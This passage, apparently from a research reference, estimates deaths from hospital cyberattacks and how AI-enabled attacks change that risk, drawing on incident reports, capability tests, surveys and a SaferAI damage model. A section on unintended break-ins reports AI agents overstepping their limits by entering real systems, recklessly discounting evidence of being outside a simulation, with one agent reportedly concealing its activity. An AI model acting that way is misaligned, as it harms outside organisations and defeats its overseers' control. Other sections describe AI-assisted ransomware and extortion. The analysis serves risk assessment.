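A patient delayed by a marathon still arrives at a hospital that is working normally. At an attacked hospital, delays continue after the patient arrives, as staff wait for blood results and treat patients without knowing their histories. Several departments may fail the same patient in turn, and the combined harm could be greater than the sum of the harms from each delay. Figures from studies of delayed care will therefore tend to understate the risk to patients who stay at an attacked hospital. They better fit patients diverted to a hospital with working computers.

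Closed roads also reopen by the evening, while disruption from an attack can last for weeks. Strikes are more similar in length, with a median of 19 days in New York, but American unions must give hospitals ten days' notice. Hospitals get no notice of an attack, so staff have no time to discharge patients or postpone operations beforehand.

Triage, however, can protect the most urgent patients from delays. In San Diego, waits in the emergency department grew much longer, but patients with suspected strokes got brain scans as quickly as before. Applying the risk from the marathon study to everyone who waited longer would have predicted many deaths among people with minor injuries such as sprained ankles. The added risk should apply only to patients with time-critical conditions, and only to the delay those patients experienced.

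Anyone making an estimate also needs to avoid counting the same deaths twice. The 1.27-point rise in mortality among patients already in attacked hospitals includes any deaths caused by late tests and treatment there, so deaths calculated from delays should be added only for other patients, such as those in diverted ambulances or waiting at home for cancer surgery.

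## What is known about AI use in attacks

The studies of deaths and delays measure how an outage affects patients, but estimating how many more outages AI will cause requires evidence of how attackers use it. That evidence consists of a few investigated attacks, tests of what AI models can do, and surveys of victims. These sources often seem to contradict one another, mostly because they measure different things.

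### Attacks that investigators have examined

The clearest case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some of them in healthcare, and to extort money from them. Claude helped to decide which data to take and drafted the ransom demands. There is little doubt about AI's role, because the criminal used Anthropic's own service, where the company could see the activity. But a developer sees only the misuse of its own models, so such reports cannot show how common AI-enabled attacks are.

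The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data but did not lock the victims' computers. The danger to patients therefore resembled the one at Vastaamo, and the death rate from outages does not apply.

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer as the first ransomware attack planned and carried out from start to finish by an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). The agent corrected a failed login in 31 seconds, and its code contained running explanations in ordinary language, which is fairly strong evidence that a model wrote it.

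Sysdig's head of threat research, Michael Clark, soon qualified the claim. A person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and supplied login details from an earlier break-in, according to the Ukrainian report *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026). Clark had also said the attack used several models, because investigators had found access keys for four AI companies' services. He later explained that the agent had stolen those keys, so they did not show which model the attack used.

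In a later attack, between 10 and 19 September 2026, a ransomware group broke into a network of schools in the United Kingdom and encrypted 37 machines (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics*). The security company Bitdefender investigated but could not see any AI model, so it had to infer whether the attackers had used one. Its researcher Marius Baciu concluded that a person and an AI agent had probably shared the work (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*).

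Much of the argument that a model wrote the commands rests on timing. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which suggests that someone was reading the results and deciding what to do next. The commands also contained a mistake typical of a model working from memory, and labels and numbered revisions that models often add.

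Baciu acknowledges the limits of this evidence. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it does not know which model the attacker used or whether a person was manually copying over the model's suggestions. The timing argument covers only nine retries, and a skilled person with alternatives ready could have matched that pace. AI use best explains all the clues together, but it remains an inference.

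Bitdefender also judged that the group already had the skill and money the attack required. If so, the schools might well have suffered the same attack without AI, and in that case the damage would not count as harm that AI added. AI would have helped the attackers by saving them time, which they could spend on other victims. Bitdefender expects more attacks of this kind in 2027 for that reason.

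### Warnings about automated attacks

Government warnings suggest that AI agents became a regular part of attacks in the second half of 2026. Many of the warnings concern ARTEX, a program that lets language models carry out several stages of a break-in with little human direction. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing. Criminals have used it since at least August against organisations in many industries, including healthcare, according to an FBI notice reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

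The FBI describes effects on several terms of the formula for expected deaths. People with little technical skill can use ARTEX to attack many organisations at once, which raises the number of attempts. In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which leaves defenders little time to respond. In another case, attackers compromised a backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, a figure that includes failed attempts. Hospitals also depend on suppliers, so a similar attack could increase the number of hospitals disrupted by each successful attack.

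The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, says it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI hacking frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. According to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they target. Authorities in Switzerland, Italy and Germany have issued similar alerts (Otto, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, 2026). If the agencies are right, established defences still work against these attacks but have to withstand more of them.

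None of this evidence gives a rate of AI use in attacks. "Numerous" could mean 20 incidents or 2,000, and a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). On 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI called ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. The announcement uses "super intelligence" for the language-model agents in tools like ARTEX, so its title is not evidence of a new and far more capable system.

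### No confirmed harm to patients

As of early December 2026, no public investigation has tied an AI-enabled attack to a patient's injury or death, or documented AI carrying out an attack that shut down a hospital's clinical systems. The FBI lists healthcare among the industries that ARTEX users have targeted, but its notice doesn't name any hospitals.

This is weak evidence that no patient has been harmed, because investigators can rarely show either that attackers used AI or that an outage injured someone. No American authority has attributed any of the deaths implied by the Medicare study to an attack, so there would be no confirmed death even if AI had run every one of those attacks. ARTEX has also existed only since July, and the death linked to the Synnovis attack in London took a year to become public.

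Timing alone does not show that AI caused an outage. The FBI issued its ARTEX notice on 13 November, during a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation regulator. Officials had not linked any of these failures to ARTEX (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*), and several had ordinary technical causes. Monadnock Community Hospital detected its incident five days before the notice, but the closeness of the dates is not evidence of how the attackers got in.

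### What models can do in tests

Tests don't require guessing what an attacker used, because the testers choose the model and watch it work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). The exercise had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

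With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%. No staff defended the simulated network, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. This limitation matters less for a hospital with few security staff than for a bank. The test dates from April 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

Criminals do not always have access to the strongest models. Developers can restrict who uses a closed model, watch for misuse and cut off accounts, as Anthropic did with the extortionist. They cannot do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that these models trail the best closed ones by about half a year. If that gap holds for the British test, open-weight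 models would have reached the April result by about November.

A developer can make an open-weight model less useful to attackers before releasing it, but the effect was only partial in the one clear example. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

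Attackers may not need the best model. The most common models on ARTEX systems that attackers controlled were Chinese ones with adequate ability, low cost and weak safeguards, according to the FBI notice in Salina Post. Scores for the strongest closed models may therefore overstate the ability of the models most criminals used in 2026, and are a better guide to the models criminals could download in 2027.

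Even a high score on a test of whether a model can break into a practice network cannot be converted into a number of attacks on hospitals. The test does not measure how many criminals would try, whether they would choose hospitals, or whether a hospital could restore its records from backups the next day.

### Break-ins that nobody intended

AI agents have also broken into real systems without a criminal directing them. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation.

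Models from more than one developer have entered real companies' systems. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

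In these tests, someone had asked the model to hack something. An incident in Australia is more worrying for healthcare because the agent had an ordinary research task. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). It was working on health research at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

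*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said the agent appeared to have tried to hide its activity. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Concealment would matter in a hospital because staff cannot shut out an intruder they have not noticed.

Opening a statistics portal's files would not delay anyone's treatment, because hospital wards do not run on it. An agent with a research task also has no reason to lock a hospital's computers and demand money. It could still disable them by accident, and the faulty CrowdStrike update caused outages at hundreds of hospitals without any attacker.

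These incidents are good evidence that an agent can break into a health system without anyone asking it to. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because calculating a rate would require the number of tasks that agents completed without incident. An estimate of harm from AI should list unintended break-ins separately from criminal attacks, because better isolation of test systems would reduce unintended break-ins but police action against ransomware groups would not.

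### The claim that AI was linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* comes from an annual survey by Semperis, which sells security and recovery software. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries and eight industries. All of them worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026).

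The link to AI is very loose. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* summarises its headline figure of 84% as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems. Semperis does not say that it added these two figures to get 84%, but if it did, more than half of the total concerns attackers exploiting a victim's AI, which they can do without using AI themselves.

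The headline also presents a share of victims as a share of attacks. The two differ because 69% of the surveyed organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. Suppose every organisation suffered two attacks, and each attack independently had a 60% chance of involving AI. Then 84% of organisations would have experienced at least one attack involving AI (1 − 0.4² = 0.84), although only 60% of attacks involved it.

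It is also unclear how the respondents knew. A polished phishing email could come from a language model or a competent writer. Bitdefender concluded that the attackers in the schools case had probably used AI only after reconstructing the attack in detail, and most victims never get such a reconstruction. By contrast, only 0.4% of ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI. Many of the survey answers are probably suspicions, and the complaints probably miss most real cases, so the true share could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

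The 84% figure would not measure AI's effect even if it were exactly right. The survey left out organisations that had stopped every attack, so it cannot show whether attacks that use AI succeed more often. That depends on how common AI is among all attempts:

**relative success of AI-enabled attacks = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]**

Here *s* is the share of successful attacks that used AI, and *a* is the share of all attempts that did. If *s* is 84%, AI-enabled attacks would be 3.5 times as likely to succeed as others when *a* is 60%, equally likely when *a* is 84%, and less likely when *a* is 90%. AI might still have increased the number of attempts, but a survey of victims cannot show that either.

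In a 2026 survey by Proofpoint, another security company, 65% of organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack said AI had made the attack more effective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. To answer accurately, a respondent would have to know how the same attack would have gone without AI, so the result is better evidence of what security staff believe than of AI's actual effect.

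Neither percentage should be used to estimate deaths, because neither separates the attacks that AI made possible from those that would have happened anyway. The surveys do support the more modest conclusion that security staff in many countries now regard AI as a normal part of ransomware attacks.

### More known flaws, and slow repairs

AI has increased the number of security flaws people find. More than 100,000 entered public records between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, and the security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

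The number of exploited flaws can grow even when the percentage stays steady. In 2026, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. If the percentages are comparable, attackers had about twice as many exploited flaws to choose from. The 2026 figure could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws that researchers recorded in the autumn.

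Doubling the number of exploited flaws would not necessarily double the number of attacks on hospitals. Attackers can exploit a flaw only where the affected software is in use, so one flaw in a common product can matter more than 100 in obscure ones. They can also break in by other means. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been attacked, found that exploited flaws were no longer the most common starting point of ransomware attacks, as they had been for the previous three years.

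A software flaw becomes less dangerous once the maker has written a repair and users have installed it. Makers are falling behind even on writing the repairs. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that AI has found through its Glasswing project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of these flaws were on record as repaired.

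Hospitals then have to install the repairs, which they have a poor record of doing. Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions of Windows two months before WannaCry struck the NHS in May 2017. Britain's National Audit Office found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that all the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions. This evidence is old, and many hospitals have improved since. But in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, Geller (2026) reports that experts still blame tight budgets, weak regulation and industry consolidation for serious security risks in American healthcare.

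If hospitals struggled to install one important fix in two months, twice as many known flaws will probably leave more of their systems exposed. Small hospitals may have the most trouble. Sophos found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees were falling further behind larger ones at stopping attackers before they encrypted data. That survey covers many industries, so it supports testing a higher probability that attacks on small hospitals succeed, but it doesn't show how much higher the probability should be.

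### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can also use AI, and the best-documented benefit so far is finding software flaws before criminals do. This helps hospitals only when the fixes reach them, so a surge of discoveries may help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Over several years, defenders could benefit more as software makers remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found.

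Few security leaders seem to think AI has improved their organisations' defences. In January and February 2026, a survey of 100 American security leaders commissioned by Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, found that only 6% believed it had. With so few respondents, the true share could be from about 2% to 13%. The survey also predates the newest models and was not specific to hospitals. Semperis likewise describes defenders' results with AI as mixed.

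Because AI-enabled attacks move quickly, the FBI advises organisations to isolate affected systems automatically and let staff review the decision afterwards. This is riskier for hospitals than for offices, because a false alarm could cut doctors off from the laboratory during an emergency. Ireland's shutdown of its whole health network in 2021 caused similar disruption, so a faster response reduces harm only if it is also selective.

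Some help for hospitals is still being planned. In August 2026, the health industry coalition CHAI set up a group to write guides on defending against advanced AI models and using them for defence, according to *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026).

Hospitals are also adding AI agents, which may give attackers new ways in. Imprivata, which sells access controls to hospitals, surveyed 250 health security and AI officials. Bettelheim reports that 28% of their organisations already used AI agents in daily operations and another 44% were testing them, and that 72% of respondents said staff were deploying AI tools without the IT department's formal approval. An attacker who took control of an agent with access to patients' records might be able to change a doctor's orders while every computer appeared to be working normally, and estimates based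 on outages would miss any resulting deaths.

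## Models of how AI changes the risk of attack

Tests and investigations show that AI helps attackers, but not how many more attacks succeed as a result. The most detailed attempt to estimate this is the model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, in a project led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI. It covers nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's email fraud to espionage by a leading state, and estimates the yearly damage from each:

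**annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

Two of the nine scenarios involve ransomware. In both, the attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. The targets are small companies with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million in one scenario, and large, better defended companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion in the other. Hospitals could fall into either bracket. The attacked hospitals in the THREAT database averaged $361 million in revenue, while many small rural hospitals earn far less.

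### How the model works

Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline, the damage from attackers who get no useful help from AI. For small companies, they assumed ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to pass through a series of steps, and failure at any of them ends it. The criminals have a 60% chance of getting into the network and an 80% chance of locking the data at the end, but only 6.4% of attempts get through every step. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery:

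**10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year**

This is 128 successful attacks a year. To check the baseline, Murray and colleagues scaled the groups' ransom income up to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million that the cryptocurrency tracing company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This check doesn't test the separate terms, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would produce the same income.

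Murray and colleagues then linked each term to what AI can do, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench consists of real flaws in real software, and the team used its hardest version, in which the AI has to find the flaw itself. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

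Real systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks to get 113, and treated the agent as equal to one that solves the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. This may understate the agent's ability, since it had solved a task far harder than the 14th.

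No data connect a benchmark score to a number of attacks, so Murray and colleagues used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each term and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated everything again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate estimates as five different experts. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

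Finally, they combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 100,000 draws, a computer randomly picks a value for every term from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. One draw might have 8 groups, 150 attempts each and a 3% success rate, which gives 36 successful attacks. Another might have 40 groups, 500 attempts each and a 10% success rate, for 2,000 successful attacks. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

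The simulation treats the terms as independent for a given expert and level of AI ability. If criminals make more attempts when attacks are more likely to succeed, high values will occur together more often than they do in the simulation, so it will underestimate the chance of very bad years.

### Results for ransomware

The table gives the language model's estimates for ransomware against small companies. For the scenarios with AI, each entry gives the most likely value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range. "Saturated" means an AI system that can solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

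| Term | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Chance of locking the data at the end | 80% | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
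| Total annual damage | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The upper end of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the lower end. The most likely total is almost the same as the baseline, but the two are hard to compare because the baseline is a simple multiplication, while the totals with AI are the peaks of lopsided distributions whose averages are much higher. Murray and colleagues compare averages, and on that measure late-2025 AI increased the damage. The two columns with AI are easier to compare with each other, and the most likely damage is 1.9 times as high in the saturated column as in the late-2025 column.

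The human experts predicted a much larger increase for the same scenario, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Their probability estimates were close to the language model's, with an average difference of less than 6%, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. The similar probabilities support the language model's estimates less than they appear to, because both sets of estimates started from the same baseline and a probability that starts at 60% or 80% has little room to rise.

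Neither set of estimates is clearly better. One human expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The language model sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI system, although its instructions said that this system could also do everything the weaker one could. SaferAI has not yet compared the model with records of real attacks, so nobody knows which estimates are more accurate.

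For ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage with late-2025 AI was lower than with no AI. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The language model expected AI tools to get in the criminals' way, particularly in obtaining large ransoms. It also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The simulation calculates the average of a quantity as:

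**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

If the most likely ransom is $1 million and the range is $0.2 million to $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million. If the range narrows to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million, even though nobody has given a reason to expect smaller ransoms.

An outage harms patients regardless of the ransom, so the fall is no reason to expect less harm to them. The number of successful attacks on large companies rose modestly in the same scenario.

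Damage increased with late-2025 AI in all of the nine scenarios except ransomware against large companies and state espionage. Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this proportion can't be applied to all attacks. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any scenario, partly because the language model predicted that making more attempts would attract the police.

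Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They call the results illustrative and consider them more useful for comparing risks than for predicting losses. Researchers estimating deaths can borrow the model's structure and use its results to choose which multipliers to test, but they should not treat any of them as a measured effect of AI.

### Where current models stand on the two benchmarks

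When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Cybench is now too easy to distinguish the best models. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 both solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also treats Cybench as essentially saturated.

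The best published score for finding flaws on BountyBench is still the 12.5% in the original paper, *BountyBench* (2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's database of test results, also called *BountyBench*, covers only ten agents. Because nobody has published newer scores, the 12.5% is weak evidence about current models. On about fifteen other cybersecurity tests, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, and Anthropic reports that its later models are even stronger.

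The saturated estimates therefore fit the strongest current models better than the late-2025 estimates do, at least for the terms linked to Cybench, such as the recovery cost and the chance of locking the data. The number of groups, how many attempts they make and their chance of getting in depend on BountyBench, and how well the strongest current models perform on it is unknown. These terms matter more because the human experts' estimates of total damage were much more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench.

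The late-2025 estimates are probably too low even for the open-weight models that criminals can download, if those models still trail the best closed ones by about half a year. The saturated estimates could also be too low, because a system that barely solves a benchmark's hardest task gets the same score as one that could do far more. Tests meant to last for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

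The estimates with AI also assume that every attacker uses it fully and without safeguards, while defenders change nothing. If only some attackers use AI, and they are otherwise similar to the rest, then:

**actual multiplier = 1 + share of attackers using AI × (full multiplier − 1)**

If all attackers using AI would triple the number of successful attacks, then 40% of attackers using it would raise the number by 80% (1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8). Better defences would reduce this increase.

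### Replacing dollars with patients

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can kill people, but for simplicity they measure all harm in dollars. An attack on a hospital therefore counts the same as an attack on an accounting firm that costs the same to repair. They also group healthcare with finance, commercial facilities and information technology, as targets with money and valuable data. In the workshop, some experts suggested that AI could help criminals extract more money by threatening to harm patients. The model would count the larger ransom from such an attack, but not any injuries.

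Financial loss is also a poor proxy for harm to patients. A hospital that pays a large ransom and reopens in two days may lose more money than one that refuses and works on paper for a month, but the second hospital exposes many more patients to disrupted care.

Adapting the model to estimate harm to patients would start with counting an attempted attack as successful if it disrupts clinical care. Murray and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the criminals both steal the data and lock it. Patients can also suffer if the theft fails but the computers go down, or if staff shut down the network as a precaution, as they did in Ireland.

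Researchers could multiply an existing count of attacks that disrupted hospitals by the proportional increase due to AI. They would not need to estimate how many attacks criminals attempt, because the count already reflects both the number of attempts and how often they succeed. The multiplier would have to match the year of the count. A multiplier that compares AI with no AI suits the 2016 to 2021 attacks in THREAT. Applying it to a count from 2026 would include AI's effect twice, because some of those attackers already used AI. For a recent count, researchers would need a smaller multiplier that covers only the change from current AI to future AI.

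Three terms would then replace the dollar term: hospitals disrupted per successful attack, patients exposed per hospital and added risk per patient. Cybersecurity experts can judge whether AI would make outages wider or longer, but estimating the added risk requires doctors and researchers who study patient outcomes. The existing model's closest measure of outage length is the recovery cost, which rises by only about 17% between the first and last columns of the table. Some of the experts argued that criminals who control a small company's network can already reach most of its systems, so AI would add little. This gives some reason to expect AI to increase the number of outages more than their length, but findings about small companies may not apply to hospitals.

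Injuries would need a separate calculation for each level of severity, because a total that combined late blood tests with permanent disabilities would be meaningless. The simulation would also have to sample some values jointly, because the attacks that expose the most patients may also be the most dangerous to each patient.

### Other models and forecasts

Few other models exist. The closest is GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which considers how AI could help people create destructive programs that spread by themselves, like WannaCry. For hospitals, it complements SaferAI's ransomware scenarios, because it covers rare attacks that hit many organisations at once, while the scenarios cover frequent attacks on one organisation at a time. Murray and colleagues say their method may miss extreme events, because experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they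 estimate an average. Adding a separate term for worms would be better than raising the upper end of the ransomware estimate to include them.

*Who Pays?*, from the American policy institute CSIS, discusses what AI-powered attacks could cost the economy. It measures harm in money and describes the costs as difficult to estimate.

A simpler alternative is to describe an AI system to experts and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year. Fabien, a commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, argues that this would be more accurate than multiplying answers to narrow questions. Experts who think about the total can allow for new defences, government intervention and new kinds of attack, all of which the model leaves out. Fabien also objects that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the model that combines the answers.

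SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may each be imagining a different scenario. They cite older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but say this may not apply to cyberattacks. They would like to use both methods and compare the results.

Fabien's objection is strong for the total number of attacks, which depends on how criminals, companies and governments react to one another. It is weaker for harm to patients, because someone asked directly for the number of deaths would have to guess the added risk per patient, which researchers have measured, though imprecisely. A sensible compromise is to ask experts directly how many more hospital outages to expect and take the harm per outage from medical evidence.

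### Limits on the number of attacks

Criminals have to do more than break into computers. They also have to negotiate, collect the money, avoid arrest and keep up a reputation for restoring data after payment. If AI speeds up only the technical work, these tasks will limit how many attacks a group can carry out:

**increase in attacks per group = 1 ÷ [(1 − t) + t ÷ k]**

Here *t* is the share of the group's time spent on technical work, and *k* is how many times faster AI makes that work. If *t* is 80% and *k* is 10, the group can carry out about 3.6 times as many attacks. Even if the technical work took no time, the group could carry out at most five times as many.

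At present, however, negotiation probably takes up little of the criminals' time. In SaferAI's baseline, a group of ten people makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds about 13 times, or roughly once a month. Three times as many victims would still mean fewer than one a week. Negotiating would matter more if attacks rose tenfold, but AI can do some of that work too. The criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations in 2025 used Claude to draft the ransom demands.

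Victims' willingness to pay may be a tighter limit. Murray and colleagues assume about 30% of victims pay. Some of their experts doubted that AI could raise this share much, because payment depends on company policy and law enforcement has professional negotiators who would be far better than an AI. Others thought AI could find more damaging data to threaten victims with, or write more persuasively for criminals who speak poor English. The language model predicted very little increase, because payment depends mainly on the victim's finances, backups, insurance and policies.

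Many ransomware criminals are affiliates who rent their software from a larger gang. LockBit, one such gang, required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. Some experts expected AI to let newcomers work alone with old, freely available code. Others replied that an unknown group struggles to make a credible threat. This could limit the ransoms that newcomers collect, but an attack would make a hospital's computers just as unusable whatever the attacker's reputation.

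Lower costs could also make more victims, including small hospitals, profitable to attack. In SaferAI's baseline, an attempt on a small company earns an average of about $10,600 in ransom (6.4% of $165,000), so it is profitable only if it costs less than that. If AI cut the cost of an attempt by three-quarters, criminals could make the same rate of return on targets that bring in a quarter as much.

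Assuming a fixed number of attempts per group could be badly wrong in either direction. Fabien argues that attacks could multiply rapidly if they became very profitable, but that defenders would spend more on security if they were losing heavily, and that criminals would use up the easiest targets. SaferAI's researchers agree that ignoring these reactions is a serious weakness in a model. They could link the model's terms mathematically, but the experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

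Attacks on hospitals could increase greatly before criminals ran short of targets. The attacks in THREAT affected about 0.6% of American general hospitals a year, so even a tenfold increase would affect only 6%. Better defences could more plausibly limit the increase, but hospitals with small security budgets would probably be among the last to benefit.

Falling ransom payments could change the type of attack rather than the number. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Clop used to steal and lock its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. If AI made data theft much easier and other groups followed Clop, attacks on hospitals could rise while outages fell. Applying a single multiplier to all extortion attacks would then overstate deaths from outages and understate the harm from exposed records.

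None of these limits applies to attackers who do not want money, such as a state that wants to disrupt a country's services or an AI agent that breaks into a system by mistake. A worm can also spread from one hospital to the next without anyone choosing the victims or negotiating with them.

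## A worked estimate of deaths

This section combines the medical evidence with counts of attacks to estimate how many people die from the attacks each year. The calculation is this reference's own, not a published result. It covers only the United States, where researchers have measured deaths across many attacks, and it starts from the attack rate of 2016 to 2021, before criminals had capable AI.

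**deaths per year = hospitals attacked per year × Medicare deaths per attacked hospital × deaths among all patients per Medicare death**

This is a shorter version of the formula for expected deaths. Recorded attacks have already succeeded, so a count of attacked hospitals replaces the terms for attempts, success and hospitals per success. "Medicare" here means the traditional fee-for-service programme that McGlave and colleagues studied. The last term extends their results to all other patients. It uses counts of hospital stays and deaths by age in 38 states and the District of Columbia, taken from *Changes in Hospitalizations and In-Hospital Deaths in the Initial Period* (Roemer and Welch, 2022).

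In the table, grade A means a direct, precise measurement, B a direct measurement with substantial uncertainty, C indirect evidence, and D an assumption.

| Input | Central value | Range | Source | Grade and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals attacked per year | 27 | 27 or more | McGlave and colleagues | B: a careful count that misses secret attacks |
| Medicare deaths per attacked hospital, patients there when the attack began | 0.45 | 0 to 0.77 | McGlave and colleagues | B: national data with comparison hospitals, but no clear rise in 30-day mortality |
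| Medicare deaths per attacked hospital, patients admitted in the first week | 0.25 | 0 to 0.28 | McGlave and colleagues | C: a different mix of patients could explain the rise |
| Medicare deaths at neighbouring hospitals, per attacked hospital | 0 | 0 to 0.52 | McGlave and colleagues | C: an average could hide harm to diverted emergencies |
| Ordinary hospital deaths at all ages, per death at 65 or over | 1.48 | 1.46 to 1.48 | Roemer and Welch | A: nearly every stay in most of the country |
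| Share of older inpatients in traditional Medicare | 60% | 55% to 65% | National enrolment | B: attacked hospitals may differ |
| Relative increase in deaths among patients under 65 | Same as Medicare | None to the same | Assumption | C: only the nurses' strikes give similar evidence |
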